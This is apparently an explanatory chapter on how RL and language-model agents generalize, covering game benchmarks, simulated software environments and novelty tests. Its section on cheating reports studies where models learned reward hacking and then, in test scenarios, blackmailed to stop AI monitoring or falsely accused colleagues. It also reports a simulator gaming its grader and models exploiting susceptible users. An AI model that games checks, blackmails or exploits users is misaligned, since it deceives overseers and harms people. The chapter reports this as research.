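CoinRun is a simple platform game made by OpenAI. The character has to get from the far left of a level to a coin at the far right without touching monsters or other obstacles. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they want. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on different numbers of levels for the same number of steps, then tested them on new levels from the same generator.

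| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 99% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 91% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 98% | 98% |

The agent that trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed a third of the new ones. The old and new levels came from the same program, so there was no distribution shift. The agent had seen too few levels to learn the game and had memorised much of what it saw. Some games need many more levels. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those but only 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only when agents trained on about 128,000 mazes.

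OpenAI then built Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) describe in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Agents again memorised small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on those they had trained on. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also improved scores on the training levels. The researchers think this is because easy levels teach skills the agent needs for hard ones. Larger networks also scored higher on new levels.

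In another experiment, the agent always played the same levels in the same order, restarting from the first whenever it failed. In most games it became competent at the first several levels and appeared to be making progress. When the researchers shuffled the levels, its scores showed that it had learned almost nothing general about the game.

### Why an agent should hedge

In the CoinRun experiments with 500 training levels, making the agent act more randomly during training improved its results on new levels. This helped more than several standard remedies for memorisation, including covering random parts of the screen. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation of why randomness can help.

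In one thought experiment, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map at the entrance. The map works better in the training zoos because the robot can learn to read those maps perfectly, so reinforcement learning teaches it to rely on the map. But if it reads only 90% of new maps correctly, it would do better in a new zoo by looking through the windows.

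The map contains all the information the robot needs, but a limited number of training zoos leaves it unsure how to read a new one. In the mathematical version, $D$ is everything the agent experienced in training, and $P(M \mid D)$ is the probability, given that experience, that the world works in the way described by $M$. The return that a policy $\pi$ can expect in new levels is

$$J_{\text{new}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right].$$

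This resembles the objective of domain randomization, which averages over simulators with different physics. Here the average is over every world consistent with the training levels. The agent cannot tell which of these worlds it is in, so its problem is partially observable even if the screen shows the full state of the game. The best policy for that problem may not be the best in any one of those worlds.

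A guessing game shows how this affects behaviour. An agent must name the item of clothing in a picture. It can keep guessing until it is right, but it loses a point for each wrong guess. Suppose that, given its training, a new picture is 80% likely to show a coat and 20% likely to show a shirt.

| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "coat" | No limit, since the agent never gets a shirt right |
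| Guess at random, "coat" 80% of the time | 1.0 |
| Guess at random, "coat" 67% of the time | 0.8 |
| Guess "coat", then "shirt" if that is wrong | 0.2 |

The last strategy is the best, but it requires memory. Without memory, the agent should guess each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right, which gives the 67% in the table. When Ghosh and colleagues trained an ordinary algorithm on this game, it repeated the same wrong guess indefinitely. It had learned the labels of all its training pictures, so it had never needed a second guess in training.

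They also proposed a training method that makes a policy hedge somewhat. It trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalises each for straying too far from a combined policy. The combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours, so it acts decisively where they agree and more randomly where they disagree. After training on 200 levels, the method beat a standard algorithm on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. When trained on only 50 mazes, the standard algorithm did worse on new mazes than the random policy it started from, while the new method avoided this decline.

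Hedging, like belief updating, does not help with unknown unknowns, because the equation holds only if the agent gave the real world some probability before training.

### Learning new rules within a few attempts

Google DeepMind built a much more varied world called XLand. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes each task as a combination of a game, a three-dimensional landscape and a set of other players. The game gives each player a goal, which may compete with the others' goals or require cooperation. A program can alter the landscapes gradually to create new physical challenges.

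Most of the many possible tasks in XLand would waste training time, because an agent learns little from a task it always completes or one where it never earns a reward. The training program therefore tries out candidate tasks and keeps those the agent can do sometimes but not reliably. It also rejects tasks on which a simple comparison policy often scores well, since success on those is weak evidence of skill. The tasks get harder as the agent improves. OpenAI's automatic domain randomization also adjusts difficulty to progress, but it widens the ranges of a fixed list of physical properties, while XLand changes the goals, opponents and landscapes.

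*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced a second version of XLand and an agent called AdA ("adaptive agent"). The new version added *production rules*, which determine what happens when certain objects meet. For example, a yellow pyramid and a purple ball might vanish when they touch and leave a black cube. The rules differ between tasks, and the agent may have to discover them by experiment.

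AdA gets several attempts at each task and keeps its memory when the world resets between them. Suppose the goal is to hold a black cube and there is none in the room. On its first attempt, the agent might push two objects together and see both disappear, leaving it without the materials it needs. After the reset it can try a different pair, and once it finds the right one, it can go straight to the solution on every later attempt. Its network weights stay the same throughout, so all the learning takes place in memory. DeepMind reported that AdA adapted to tasks it had never seen about as quickly as people did.

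This is the strategy of elimination from the guessing game, applied to a world with unfamiliar rules. The resets make it much easier, because AdA can ruin its materials and still get them back, while OpenAI's robot hand could not pick up a cube it had dropped. AdA had also practised on a huge number of tasks with hidden rules of the same general form. This training taught it to expect rules it would have to discover, so a new rule was a known unknown.

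### SIMA 2 in games it had not played

AdA was trained entirely in XLand. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) started instead with Gemini Flash-Lite, a general-purpose model already trained on text and images. They fine-tuned it on recordings of people playing games, then trained it further by reinforcement learning. The resulting agent, SIMA 2, sees only the screen and controls the game through the keyboard and mouse, as a person would. Its training covered seven commercial games and three research environments.

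The team tested SIMA 2 on two games they had kept out of training, ASKA and Minecraft. In ASKA, the player builds a Viking village. The Minecraft test covered 50 types of task, such as mining coal and fighting zombies. In both games, SIMA 2's success rate was over 10 percentage points higher than that of the previous version, SIMA 1. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 could complete only two types of task, while SIMA 2 completed 26 at least some of the time.

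For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never tried Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts at a sample of the tasks, these players succeeded about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. The researchers concluded that SIMA 2 was approaching the level of a first-time player, but they warned against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People more often ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored badly. People also learned the games within two or three tasks.

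Gemini's training data probably included a lot about Minecraft, so the Minecraft test was partly a test of whether it could act on that information. The data is less likely to have covered ASKA, which has been available only since June 2024. But ASKA shares many activities with the training games, one of which, Valheim, is also a Viking survival game.

Gemini's general knowledge alone was not enough to complete most tasks. Without training on gameplay, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. Gameplay training also lowered the model's scores by about 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test. The team calls these losses modest, but they are another example of fine-tuning eroding what a model learned in pretraining.

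### Practising in generated worlds

SIMA 2 can also practise without human recordings. One copy of Gemini proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another copy of Gemini scores the video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The team then trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA, the agent at first reached the passing score of 50 on less than a quarter. After several rounds of training it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. But Gemini scored both the training attempts and the final comparison, so some of the gain could come from learning what Gemini rewards. More convincingly, in a separate test where a person gave the instructions, the improved agent advanced much further through the game than before and built a shelter within an hour.

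An agent could in principle also train in worlds that another model generates. Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind, generates an interactive scene from a written description. According to the abstract of *Genie 3*, a NeurIPS talk, the model produces 24 frames per second and keeps a scene consistent for several minutes. Its developers hope it will provide an unlimited supply of training environments, and Waymo has adapted it to simulate driving.

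The SIMA Team let SIMA 2 practise in city scenes from Genie 3, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more, and also on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. So some of what the agent learned about finding its way did not depend on streets and buildings.

This result is preliminary, and the tasks were mostly navigation. Genie 3 generated the training and test scenes, so the scores can't show whether its errors would make the agent perform worse in a real landscape. The same limit applies to a robot policy tested in the simulator it was trained in.

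### Whether new rules matter more than new tasks

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that developers have been adding the wrong kind of variety. They distinguish between collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks within the same environment, and adding environments with different rules. An environment's rules determine what actions are available, what each action causes, what the agent can observe and what feedback it receives. They think only the third kind of variety prepares an agent for a world that works differently. They also apply this argument to the simulated software in which developers train language-model agents.

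A new environment counts only if the difference is visible to the agent. Let $z_{1:H}$ be the record of everything an agent observes, does and receives as feedback over $H$ steps. The distance between environments $E$ and $E'$ is

$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi}\, D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\; P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two probability distributions and the supremum picks out the exploratory policy $\pi$ that reveals the largest difference. If the distance is zero, the environments are the same as far as the agent can tell, however different their code may be. Changing the colour of a wall gives a positive distance, so the formula alone cannot identify which differences are worth training on.

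Zhang and colleagues argue that training on many tasks under one set of rules improves performance only under those rules. Nothing in the training rewards an agent for noticing that the rules have changed. They concede that more tasks may be enough if the rules will stay the same when the agent is used, and that a few carefully designed environments can be more useful than many careless ones. Critics could also object that agents may learn the quirks of artificial environments. Zhang and colleagues present the argument as a position and do not test it by training agents.

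Evidence from games partly supports transfer learning and simulation training as routes to robust AI. Procgen's agents needed thousands of levels to master a single game, and mastering it gave no reason to expect they could play another. AdA practised with many production rules and could then work out new ones. But its tasks also varied in their goals and landscapes, so its success does not show how much the variety of rules contributed.

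The comparison between SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 is harder to reconcile with their view. Only one of SIMA 2's ten training environments was new since SIMA 1, so the two agents had seen almost the same number of rule sets, yet only SIMA 2 could do much in Minecraft. The most obvious difference is that SIMA 2 was built on Gemini, but it also had reinforcement learning and other improvements, so this was not a controlled experiment. Still, it suggests that broad pretraining can help an agent in an unfamiliar game more than training on a few more rule sets, provided the agent also learns to act. The number of rule sets is probably important for agents that learn from scratch, but there is little evidence that it is the main factor for agents built on foundation models.

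### When the skill transfers but the goal does not

CoinRun also shows that an agent can cope well with a new level and still do the wrong thing. In the original game, the coin is always at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still skilfully got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

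This is *goal misgeneralization*. The agent's skills carry over to the new setting, but it uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. The reward was specified correctly, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But during training, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end always happened together, so both goals were consistent with the training data, in the terms of Ghosh and colleagues. An agent that hedged between the two goals would have tried to get the coin on its way to the right-hand end instead of ignoring it.

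A success rate can hide this problem. A later paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023) for short, trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got it in 59% of levels, which looks like partial success. But a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the researchers thought the trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent collected the coin when it happened to be in the way and otherwise went past it.

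More levels of the same kind could not have helped, because the coin would have been in the same place in every one. Goal misgeneralization did become less common as researchers placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to make the agent go after coins anywhere, including in places where it had never seen one.

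This small change helped more than training on 100,000 levels because it separated the two goals. It did not change the game's rules, so it counts as a change of task under Zhang and colleagues' definition. Variety in training needs to break misleading patterns, and having many levels or rule sets does not guarantee that. Researchers could fix CoinRun easily because they had noticed that the coin never moved. In an open setting, developers may not know which patterns in their training data will fail to hold.

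### ARC-AGI-3

The current standard test of learning unfamiliar rules is ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so players must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, but the best AI model at the time of release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

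On September 3, 2026, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each score came from a different *harness*, the software that passes a model the state of the game and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats models from all companies alike. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which let it use features OpenAI designed for managing its context, the information available to the model when it chooses a move.

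OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", while a headline in The Next Web credited the harness and not the model. The headline goes too far, since the same model chose the moves in both cases and did far better than its predecessors even with the Standard harness. But context management evidently added about 37 points. A likely reason is that a player who loses track of earlier experiments has to repeat them, and memory was also essential to AdA and to the guessing game. The 62.7% score with the Standard harness is fairer for comparing models, while the 99.9% score better shows what a complete system can do if its users get the same features.

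Either score is a remarkable improvement on the 0.5% scored less than six months earlier, and makes it hard to argue that AI systems cannot learn new rules by experiment. The games are still easier than an open setting in some respects. Developers knew the format in advance, even if they had not seen the particular games, and a system starts each game with the information that there are rules to discover. A wrong move in a game also does little harm, while a car or a robot may not get a second attempt.

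## Language-model agents trained in simulated software environments

A language-model agent that answers someone's email or edits a company's database can also make irreversible mistakes. It works in a loop in which the model writes an action, such as a command, a click or a request to another program, and reads the software's response before choosing the next action. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeats this loop a huge number of times and often fails. In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) write that this is often impractical with live services because it is expensive and risky, it can expose private data, and developers cannot reset the real world to repeat an attempt.

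### Three kinds of environment

The most faithful substitute is real software running in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computer where the agent can delete files or crash programs without affecting anything outside. But each sandbox needs its own computing resources, and developers cannot install a copy of a bank's or hospital's private system.

Developers can train a language-model agent in a program that imitates a service, with a database and a set of functions the agent can call. Another program can inspect the database to check whether the agent completed its task. Automated systems now generate these environments in large numbers. *EnvSched* (2026) lists collections of 85, 191 and 1,000 environments, and the 191-environment collection has about 7,000 scenarios. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) describes many of these environments as idealized, whereas the real services agents use are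 imperfect.

The third option is to have a language model simulate the environment. It reads the agent's action and writes what the software would have returned, so nobody has to build the software. According to *ToolSpace* (2026), such environments are prone to invented facts and inconsistent states. For example, a file that the agent deleted might reappear a few steps later. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained models on recordings of agents using tools simulated by a language model, and the models still improved on several tests, including some with real services.

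In practice, developers mix these approaches. *LAM SIMULATOR* (Hoang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the software company Salesforce that started with 16,464 public web services. Many did not work or had inadequate documentation, so the researchers kept 3,420. Because even these could become unavailable during training, the researchers also wrote 57 tools of their own.

To create tasks, people wrote question templates and a language model filled in the blanks. A fixed sequence of tool calls computed the right answer to each question. An agent then tried to answer it, sometimes with different tools. The system kept an attempt for training only if the answer was right and the agent had corrected any error in the very next action, so agents trained on these attempts also learned to recover from mistakes.

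After training on its own successful attempts, GPT-4o improved by 4.1% on ToolBench, a general test of tool use, and by 24.1% on CRMArena, which simulates customer-relations work. The weaker GPT-4o mini gained 49.3% on CRMArena. Training covered four of the six kinds of CRMArena task the researchers used, so part of that gain probably came from practising them.

### Training a model to play the environment

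The Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba went further and trained a model specifically to imitate software. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), published in June, describes a world model that works in text. Given a description of the environment $c$ and all the observations $o$ and actions $a$ so far, the model $f_\theta$ predicts the next observation:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\, o_{\le t},\, a_{\le t}).$$

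For example, if the agent opens a file it wrote eight steps earlier, the model has to reproduce the contents exactly. If the agent runs a program that needs more memory than the machine has, the model has to predict the error message.

The team collected more than 10 million recorded interactions with seven kinds of environment: command-line terminals, code repositories, search engines, external tools, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. Training had three stages:

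1. The model continued its pretraining on these recordings and on texts about fields such as law and medicine, since imitating a hospital's records system requires medical knowledge. Many responses merely repeat the agent's request, so the team left most of that text out of the training objective.
2. The team fine-tuned the model on 7,094 examples in which it reasons about what will happen before it writes its prediction.
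3. Reinforcement learning used about 92,000 further examples. Another language model compared each prediction with the real response and scored its format, facts, consistency, realism and completeness. Programs that checked for exact correctness supplied a tenth of the reward.

During the third stage, the model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its predictions, which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. In response, the team relied on the programs' checks and required exact matches wherever a response had only one correct form.

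The team tested the finished model on 2,170 real responses not seen in training. The larger version scored 58.7 out of 100, only slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (58.3) and four points above the model it was built from (54.7). All the models did poorly at imitating search engines, where the best score was 37.8. So even a specially trained simulator makes many errors, especially about facts.

In another experiment, the team applied the third stage to a smaller model using only terminal data. Its score rose by 14.2 points on terminals, and also by 11.5 on code repositories, 11.8 on search and 5.0 on external tools. The team takes this as evidence that the model learned general knowledge about how environments respond to actions. However, the gains on the other three appeared within the first ten training steps, and the training and the test used similar scoring criteria, so the model may partly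 have learned what scores well.

### Four thousand environments from a few recordings

The team used OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that manage calendars, sort email and organise files, to test whether the simulator could train useful agents. The team's world model had not been trained on OpenClaw. The team reduced each of a small set of real recordings to a starting state (such as the installed applications, accounts and files) and a user's request. It then varied the states and rewrote the requests, sometimes combining several goals or changing the difficulty. This produced about 4,000 simulated environments, each with criteria for judging whether the agent had succeeded.

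A smaller Qwen model was trained in these environments, with up to 50 turns per task. The environment was simulated by Qwen-AgentWorld in one version and by the general-purpose model Qwen3.6-Plus in another.

| Agent's training | Claw-Eval score | QwenClawBench score |
|---|---|---|
| No simulated practice | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Practice with Qwen3.6-Plus | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Practice with Qwen-AgentWorld | 69.7 | 55.0 |

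Practice with the general model, Qwen3.6-Plus, made little difference, while practice with Qwen-AgentWorld raised the scores by 4.3 and 7.1 points. But Qwen3.6-Plus was a weak comparison because it had scored only 50.8 on the team's prediction test, below the 54.7 of the model from which Qwen-AgentWorld was built. The experiment shows that the choice of simulator matters, but not how much Qwen-AgentWorld's special training contributed. Using the original model as a simulator would have shown that contribution.

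The count of 4,000 environments also overstates their variety. The files, accounts and goals varied, but the platform mostly worked the same way throughout. Most of the 4,000 would count as new tasks within one environment under Zhang and colleagues' definition.

In a separate experiment with external tools, practice with Qwen-AgentWorld helped agents more when the simulator had detailed instructions for each task, including what should happen at each step and which errors to introduce. On one test, Tool Decathlon, practice without these instructions slightly lowered the agent's score, from 32.4 to 31.5, while practice with them raised it to 36.1. On a second test, MCPMark, the agent scored 21.5 without practice, 24.6 after practice without the instructions and 33.8 after practice with them.

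According to the team, ordinary practice failed because the simulator had too little information to respond faithfully. The detailed instructions supplied information but were also designed to make the tasks harder, so the results do not show which change helped more.

### Practice in an invented world

An agent trained on a simulated search engine may later treat the simulator's invented facts as true. The team avoided this by making the whole world fictional. It built 1,000 settings, each based on a database of 300 to 500 invented but consistent records, such as a ranking of smartphones on sale in 2029. The agent could not answer from memory, so it had to learn to search.

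After this practice, the smaller agent's score on WideSearch, a test of collecting information from the real web, rose from 34.0 to 50.3. A much larger agent's score rose from 70.1 to 74.0. An agent that practised for as many steps as the smaller agent, but with a live search engine, scored 45.6, so the fictional world was at least a competitive substitute for live search on this test.

The two smaller agents also developed different habits. The simulator had instructions to keep full answers out of its search summaries, so the agent trained with it learned to open more web pages, going from 2.5 per task to 4.0. The live search engine's summaries often contained enough information, and the agent trained with it came to open only 1.5. The simulator-trained agent kept its habit in the real world. This probably helped on WideSearch, which rewards thorough collection, but a harmful habit could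 carry over in the same way.

Training a model to predict an environment can also prepare it to act in one. After an agent was trained only to predict single responses, without using any tools, it scored higher on tasks requiring many steps. Its score rose from 33.3 to 39.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and from 53.6 to 64.9 on Claw-Eval. The agent also predicted the terminal's responses more accurately in its written reasoning, with the share of correct predictions rising from 69.9% to 78.3%.

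This suggests that the agent had learned to anticipate the results of its actions. However, it started as an unfinished model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and the team did not compare the training in prediction with the same amount of reinforcement learning on something else. The finished model of the same size had scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval without it.

### When agents learn to cheat

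Programs that check an agent's work can have flaws too. In *reward hacking*, an agent earns a high reward by exploiting such a flaw instead of doing the task. A robot that learns to exploit an error in simulated physics usually just fails in the real world, but a language model that learns to cheat can misbehave in situations unrelated to the original flaw.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, demonstrated this by replicating work that Anthropic published in November 2025. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct solutions would fail, and the instructions hinted at ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. They then trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on these problems by reinforcement learning, and repeated the training five times. By the end, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time.

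The researchers next tested the models on unrelated scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from introducing a system that monitors AI. In another, it could gain more influence by falsely accusing a colleague of breaking the law. An automated auditor also tested the models in 101 other scenarios that could bring out deception or harmful cooperation. Misbehaviour increased at about the same point in training as cheating, but did not increase in models that never learned to cheat.

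Two remedies worked. One was to repair the programming tasks so that cheating no longer earned reward. The other was *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions state that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never learned to cheat. This fits the idea that cheating leads to wider misbehavior when the model represents cheating as wrong. Unlike goal misgeneralization, this problem starts with a flawed reward.

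Repairing tasks is the better remedy for known flaws, because it also stops the cheating. Inoculation prompting might help with flaws that developers have not found, but the evidence for it is mixed. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, in which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

A third remedy failed. Before the reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, the four models prepared this way misbehaved more than the five unprepared ones, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's stated views were therefore a poor guide to how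 it would generalise from later training.

These results come from one model and one set of tasks, and other language models did the scoring. But *Countdown-Code* (2026) also reports that reward hacking learned on its test tasks carried over to domains the models had not trained on.

### What makes the problem better or worse

A more capable model is not necessarily safer. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 open models to please simulated users. Half the users would reward harmful encouragement, such as support for a plan to start smoking, though the models could also earn high rewards with safe answers. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated this half than the more cautious half.

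Larger models exploited the susceptible users less when playing a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when giving advice as a general assistant (+0.81). Further experiments traced the reversal to features of the environment, including the model's assigned role and how openly the text revealed that a user was susceptible. Most standard safety tests failed to predict which models would behave badly. Exploitation is also easy to miss in an average score because the model can still treat other users well.

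The data a model saw earlier may matter too. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, using a small model trained from scratch on an artificial language. Every question had two valid kinds of answer, and they arbitrarily called one "aligned" and the other "misaligned". They pretrained the model on a mixture, taught it to give aligned answers everywhere, and then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers to one task in one subject area. They then measured how far the misaligned answers spread to other subject areas.

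For the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18% whether misaligned answers made up 32.5% or 100% of the pretraining examples. For the hardest task, it rose from about 7% to 15% over the same range. Misaligned answers also became more common in the area where the researchers taught them, but this doesn't explain the whole increase, because the spread relative to that area grew from 20% to 37%.

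So pretraining data can affect how widely a later fault spreads, at least for tasks the model has not learned well. But the artificial answers had no harmful meaning, and even the lowest share was nearly a third of the data. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much harmful text it would take to affect a commercial model.

Askin and colleagues also found that a model can become misaligned when trained on a misaligned model's outputs, even if those outputs look harmless. They trained Llama models on a misaligned model's answers to ordinary questions, after removing any answers that seemed misaligned. On average, the new models gave misaligned answers to 57.6% of test questions, compared with 6.7% before this training. Developers often train new agents on older agents' recorded work, and checking those recordings is therefore not enough if the older agent is unsafe. However,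 fine-tuning misaligned models on good answers from almost any single task and subject area restored good behaviour broadly.

### Telling a test from the world

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had acted on real organizations' systems during misconfigured tests. Developers therefore cannot rely on an agent to recognize when its actions have real consequences. Better simulators make this harder to recognize because they respond more like the real software. An agent that is careful only when it believes the setting is real can do harm if it guesses wrong once. Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness, since a model that learns to cheat when it has permission must also recognize when it lacks permission. Developers need to block access to outside systems during tests and train agents to observe the same limits whether or not they think they are in a simulation.

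## Tests of agents against changes they were not told about

Developers cannot easily test an agent on changes they did not anticipate if they also design the tests. DARPA, the agency behind the Subterranean Challenge, separated testing from development in a programme called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), which ran from 2019 to 2023. Ten teams built agents, and six evaluation teams changed the rules, objects or physics of a task after the agents had finished training. The programme kept the builders from learning what would change. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), which opens a special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the programme.

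### Eight kinds of novelty

SAIL-ON defined a novelty as a situation that violates an assumption, stated or unstated, in an agent's model of the world. This makes novelty relative to the agent, as in Dietterich's definition of an unknown unknown. For example, a heavier ball is a novelty to a bowling robot that assumes a fixed weight, but not to one that weighs each ball before throwing it.

The programme distinguished eight kinds of novelty, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess:

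| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The opponent takes more time over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Capturing an opponent's piece also costs the player a piece |
| Environment | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
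| Events | Captured pieces return to the game after a delay |

The test domains included Angry Birds, Minecraft, Monopoly, the shooting game VizDoom, and CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Other domains required the agent to recognise images or activities. By the end of the programme, each agent had to cope with all eight kinds of novelty in three domains and in a separate military domain.

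SAIL-ON was a stricter test than most, but every team knew that something would change and had built its agent to expect it. In the final phase, the teams also knew the eight kinds of change, because their agents had to use them to describe what had changed. The evaluators could test only changes that they had thought of and programmed.

### Scores for noticing and recovering

In each trial, an agent plays a series of ordinary games and then, without warning, a series of altered ones. A strong baseline agent with no mechanism for handling novelty plays the same series. The evaluators repeat the trial many times and introduce the change at different points.

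Three scores measure how well the agent notices a change: the share of trials in which it reports a change only after one has happened, the number of altered games it plays before reporting the change, and the share of trials with a false alarm.

The scores for recovery depend on two ratios. Let $P_\alpha$ be the agent's performance and $P_\beta$ the baseline's, before ("pre") or after ("post") the change. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) and performance task improvement (PTI) are

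$$\text{NRP} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\beta,\text{pre}}}, \qquad \text{PTI} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\alpha,\text{post}} + P_{\beta,\text{post}}}.$$

Suppose the baseline wins 80% of ordinary games and 30% of altered ones, while the agent wins 60% of altered games. The agent's NRP is $60/80 = 0.75$, so its win rate in altered games is three quarters of the baseline's in ordinary games. Its PTI is $60/(60 + 30) = 0.67$; a PTI of 0.5 would mean that it only matched the baseline. The evaluators also calculate both ratios for the first 10% of altered games, and PTI for the last 10%, to distinguish quick recovery from slow recovery.

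Either ratio can mislead on its own. If the baseline loses every altered game, an agent that wins 1% of them gets a perfect PTI of 1. An agent that was better than the baseline before the change can perform much worse after it and still have an NRP of 1.

None of these scores measures how well an agent characterizes a change. The teams developed methods for this, but Holder and colleagues report that these methods did not significantly help agents adapt. Some agents also did not need to detect the change accurately, because it did not affect the methods they used. For example, a chess program that ignores the clock will play just as well when its opponent slows down.

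### Angry Birds with altered physics

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), which later appeared in the special issue, tests agents in Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. It uses five physical scenarios: applying one force, applying several forces, and making objects roll, fall or slide. The researchers designed one novelty of each of the eight kinds and applied it to every scenario, which gave 40 types of altered task. A program can generate unlimited variations of each type by moving the objects around.

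The agent must not be able to avoid the change. In a bowling game, for example, a slippery lane meets this requirement because it affects every throw, while a new picture on the wall does not. The researchers therefore divided each solution into the agent's action, the movements that follow, and the final contact, and made sure the change affected at least one of them.

The trials paired each altered task with an ordinary one that needed a different solution, so an agent could not succeed by repeating what had worked before. Noticing the change was trivial because the old solution stopped working, so the trials mainly measured adaptation.

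The test covered 11 agents. Three followed hand-written strategies, four used standard learning methods (two of which kept learning during the test), three were designed to adapt, and one acted at random. People did far better than any of them. Some agents that were good at the ordinary tasks did significantly worse after the change, and the agents that adapted usually did so more slowly than people.

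Testing the same novelty in different scenarios makes these results more informative than a single score, because an agent that copes with a novelty when objects roll but not when they fall has probably found a trick that works in one scenario. People had an advantage, since they brought a lifetime of experience with moving objects. The agents date from 2023 or earlier, so current models may come closer to human performance.

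### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An agent can sometimes recognise that an input is unlike its training data before it makes a mistake. The simplest detector measures the distance from a new input $x_q$ to the nearest example in the training data $D$:

$$A(x_q) = \min_{x \in D} d(x_q, x).$$

If $A$ exceeds a chosen threshold, the system treats the input as new. The distance $d$ is hard to choose because two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel, so developers usually compare the features a network has learned.

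Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs can fail badly. Dietterich's 2024 progress report describes an experiment in which a network trained on 80 classes of image had to detect images from 20 others. The score was the probability that the detector rates a random image from a new class as more unusual than a random image from a familiar class. Two distance-based methods scored 0.51 and 0.44, no better than guessing. A method that used the classifier's own outputs scored 0.72.

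That method uses the *maximum logit*. For each class $k$, the network multiplies its features $z_j$ by learned weights $w_{jk}$ and adds them up, and the detector flags an image if even the highest total is low:

$$\max_k \sum_j w_{jk} z_j.$$

In later experiments, with more careful training and on other collections, its scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.91. Dietterich's explanation is that the network detects when familiar features are missing, rather than when new ones appear. Suppose an elephant's head, ears and legs each add 6 to the total for "elephant", giving 18. If a tree hides the head and ears, the total falls to 6 and the detector raises a false alarm. If the elephant has wings, the total is still 18, because telling the known classes apart never required a feature for wings.

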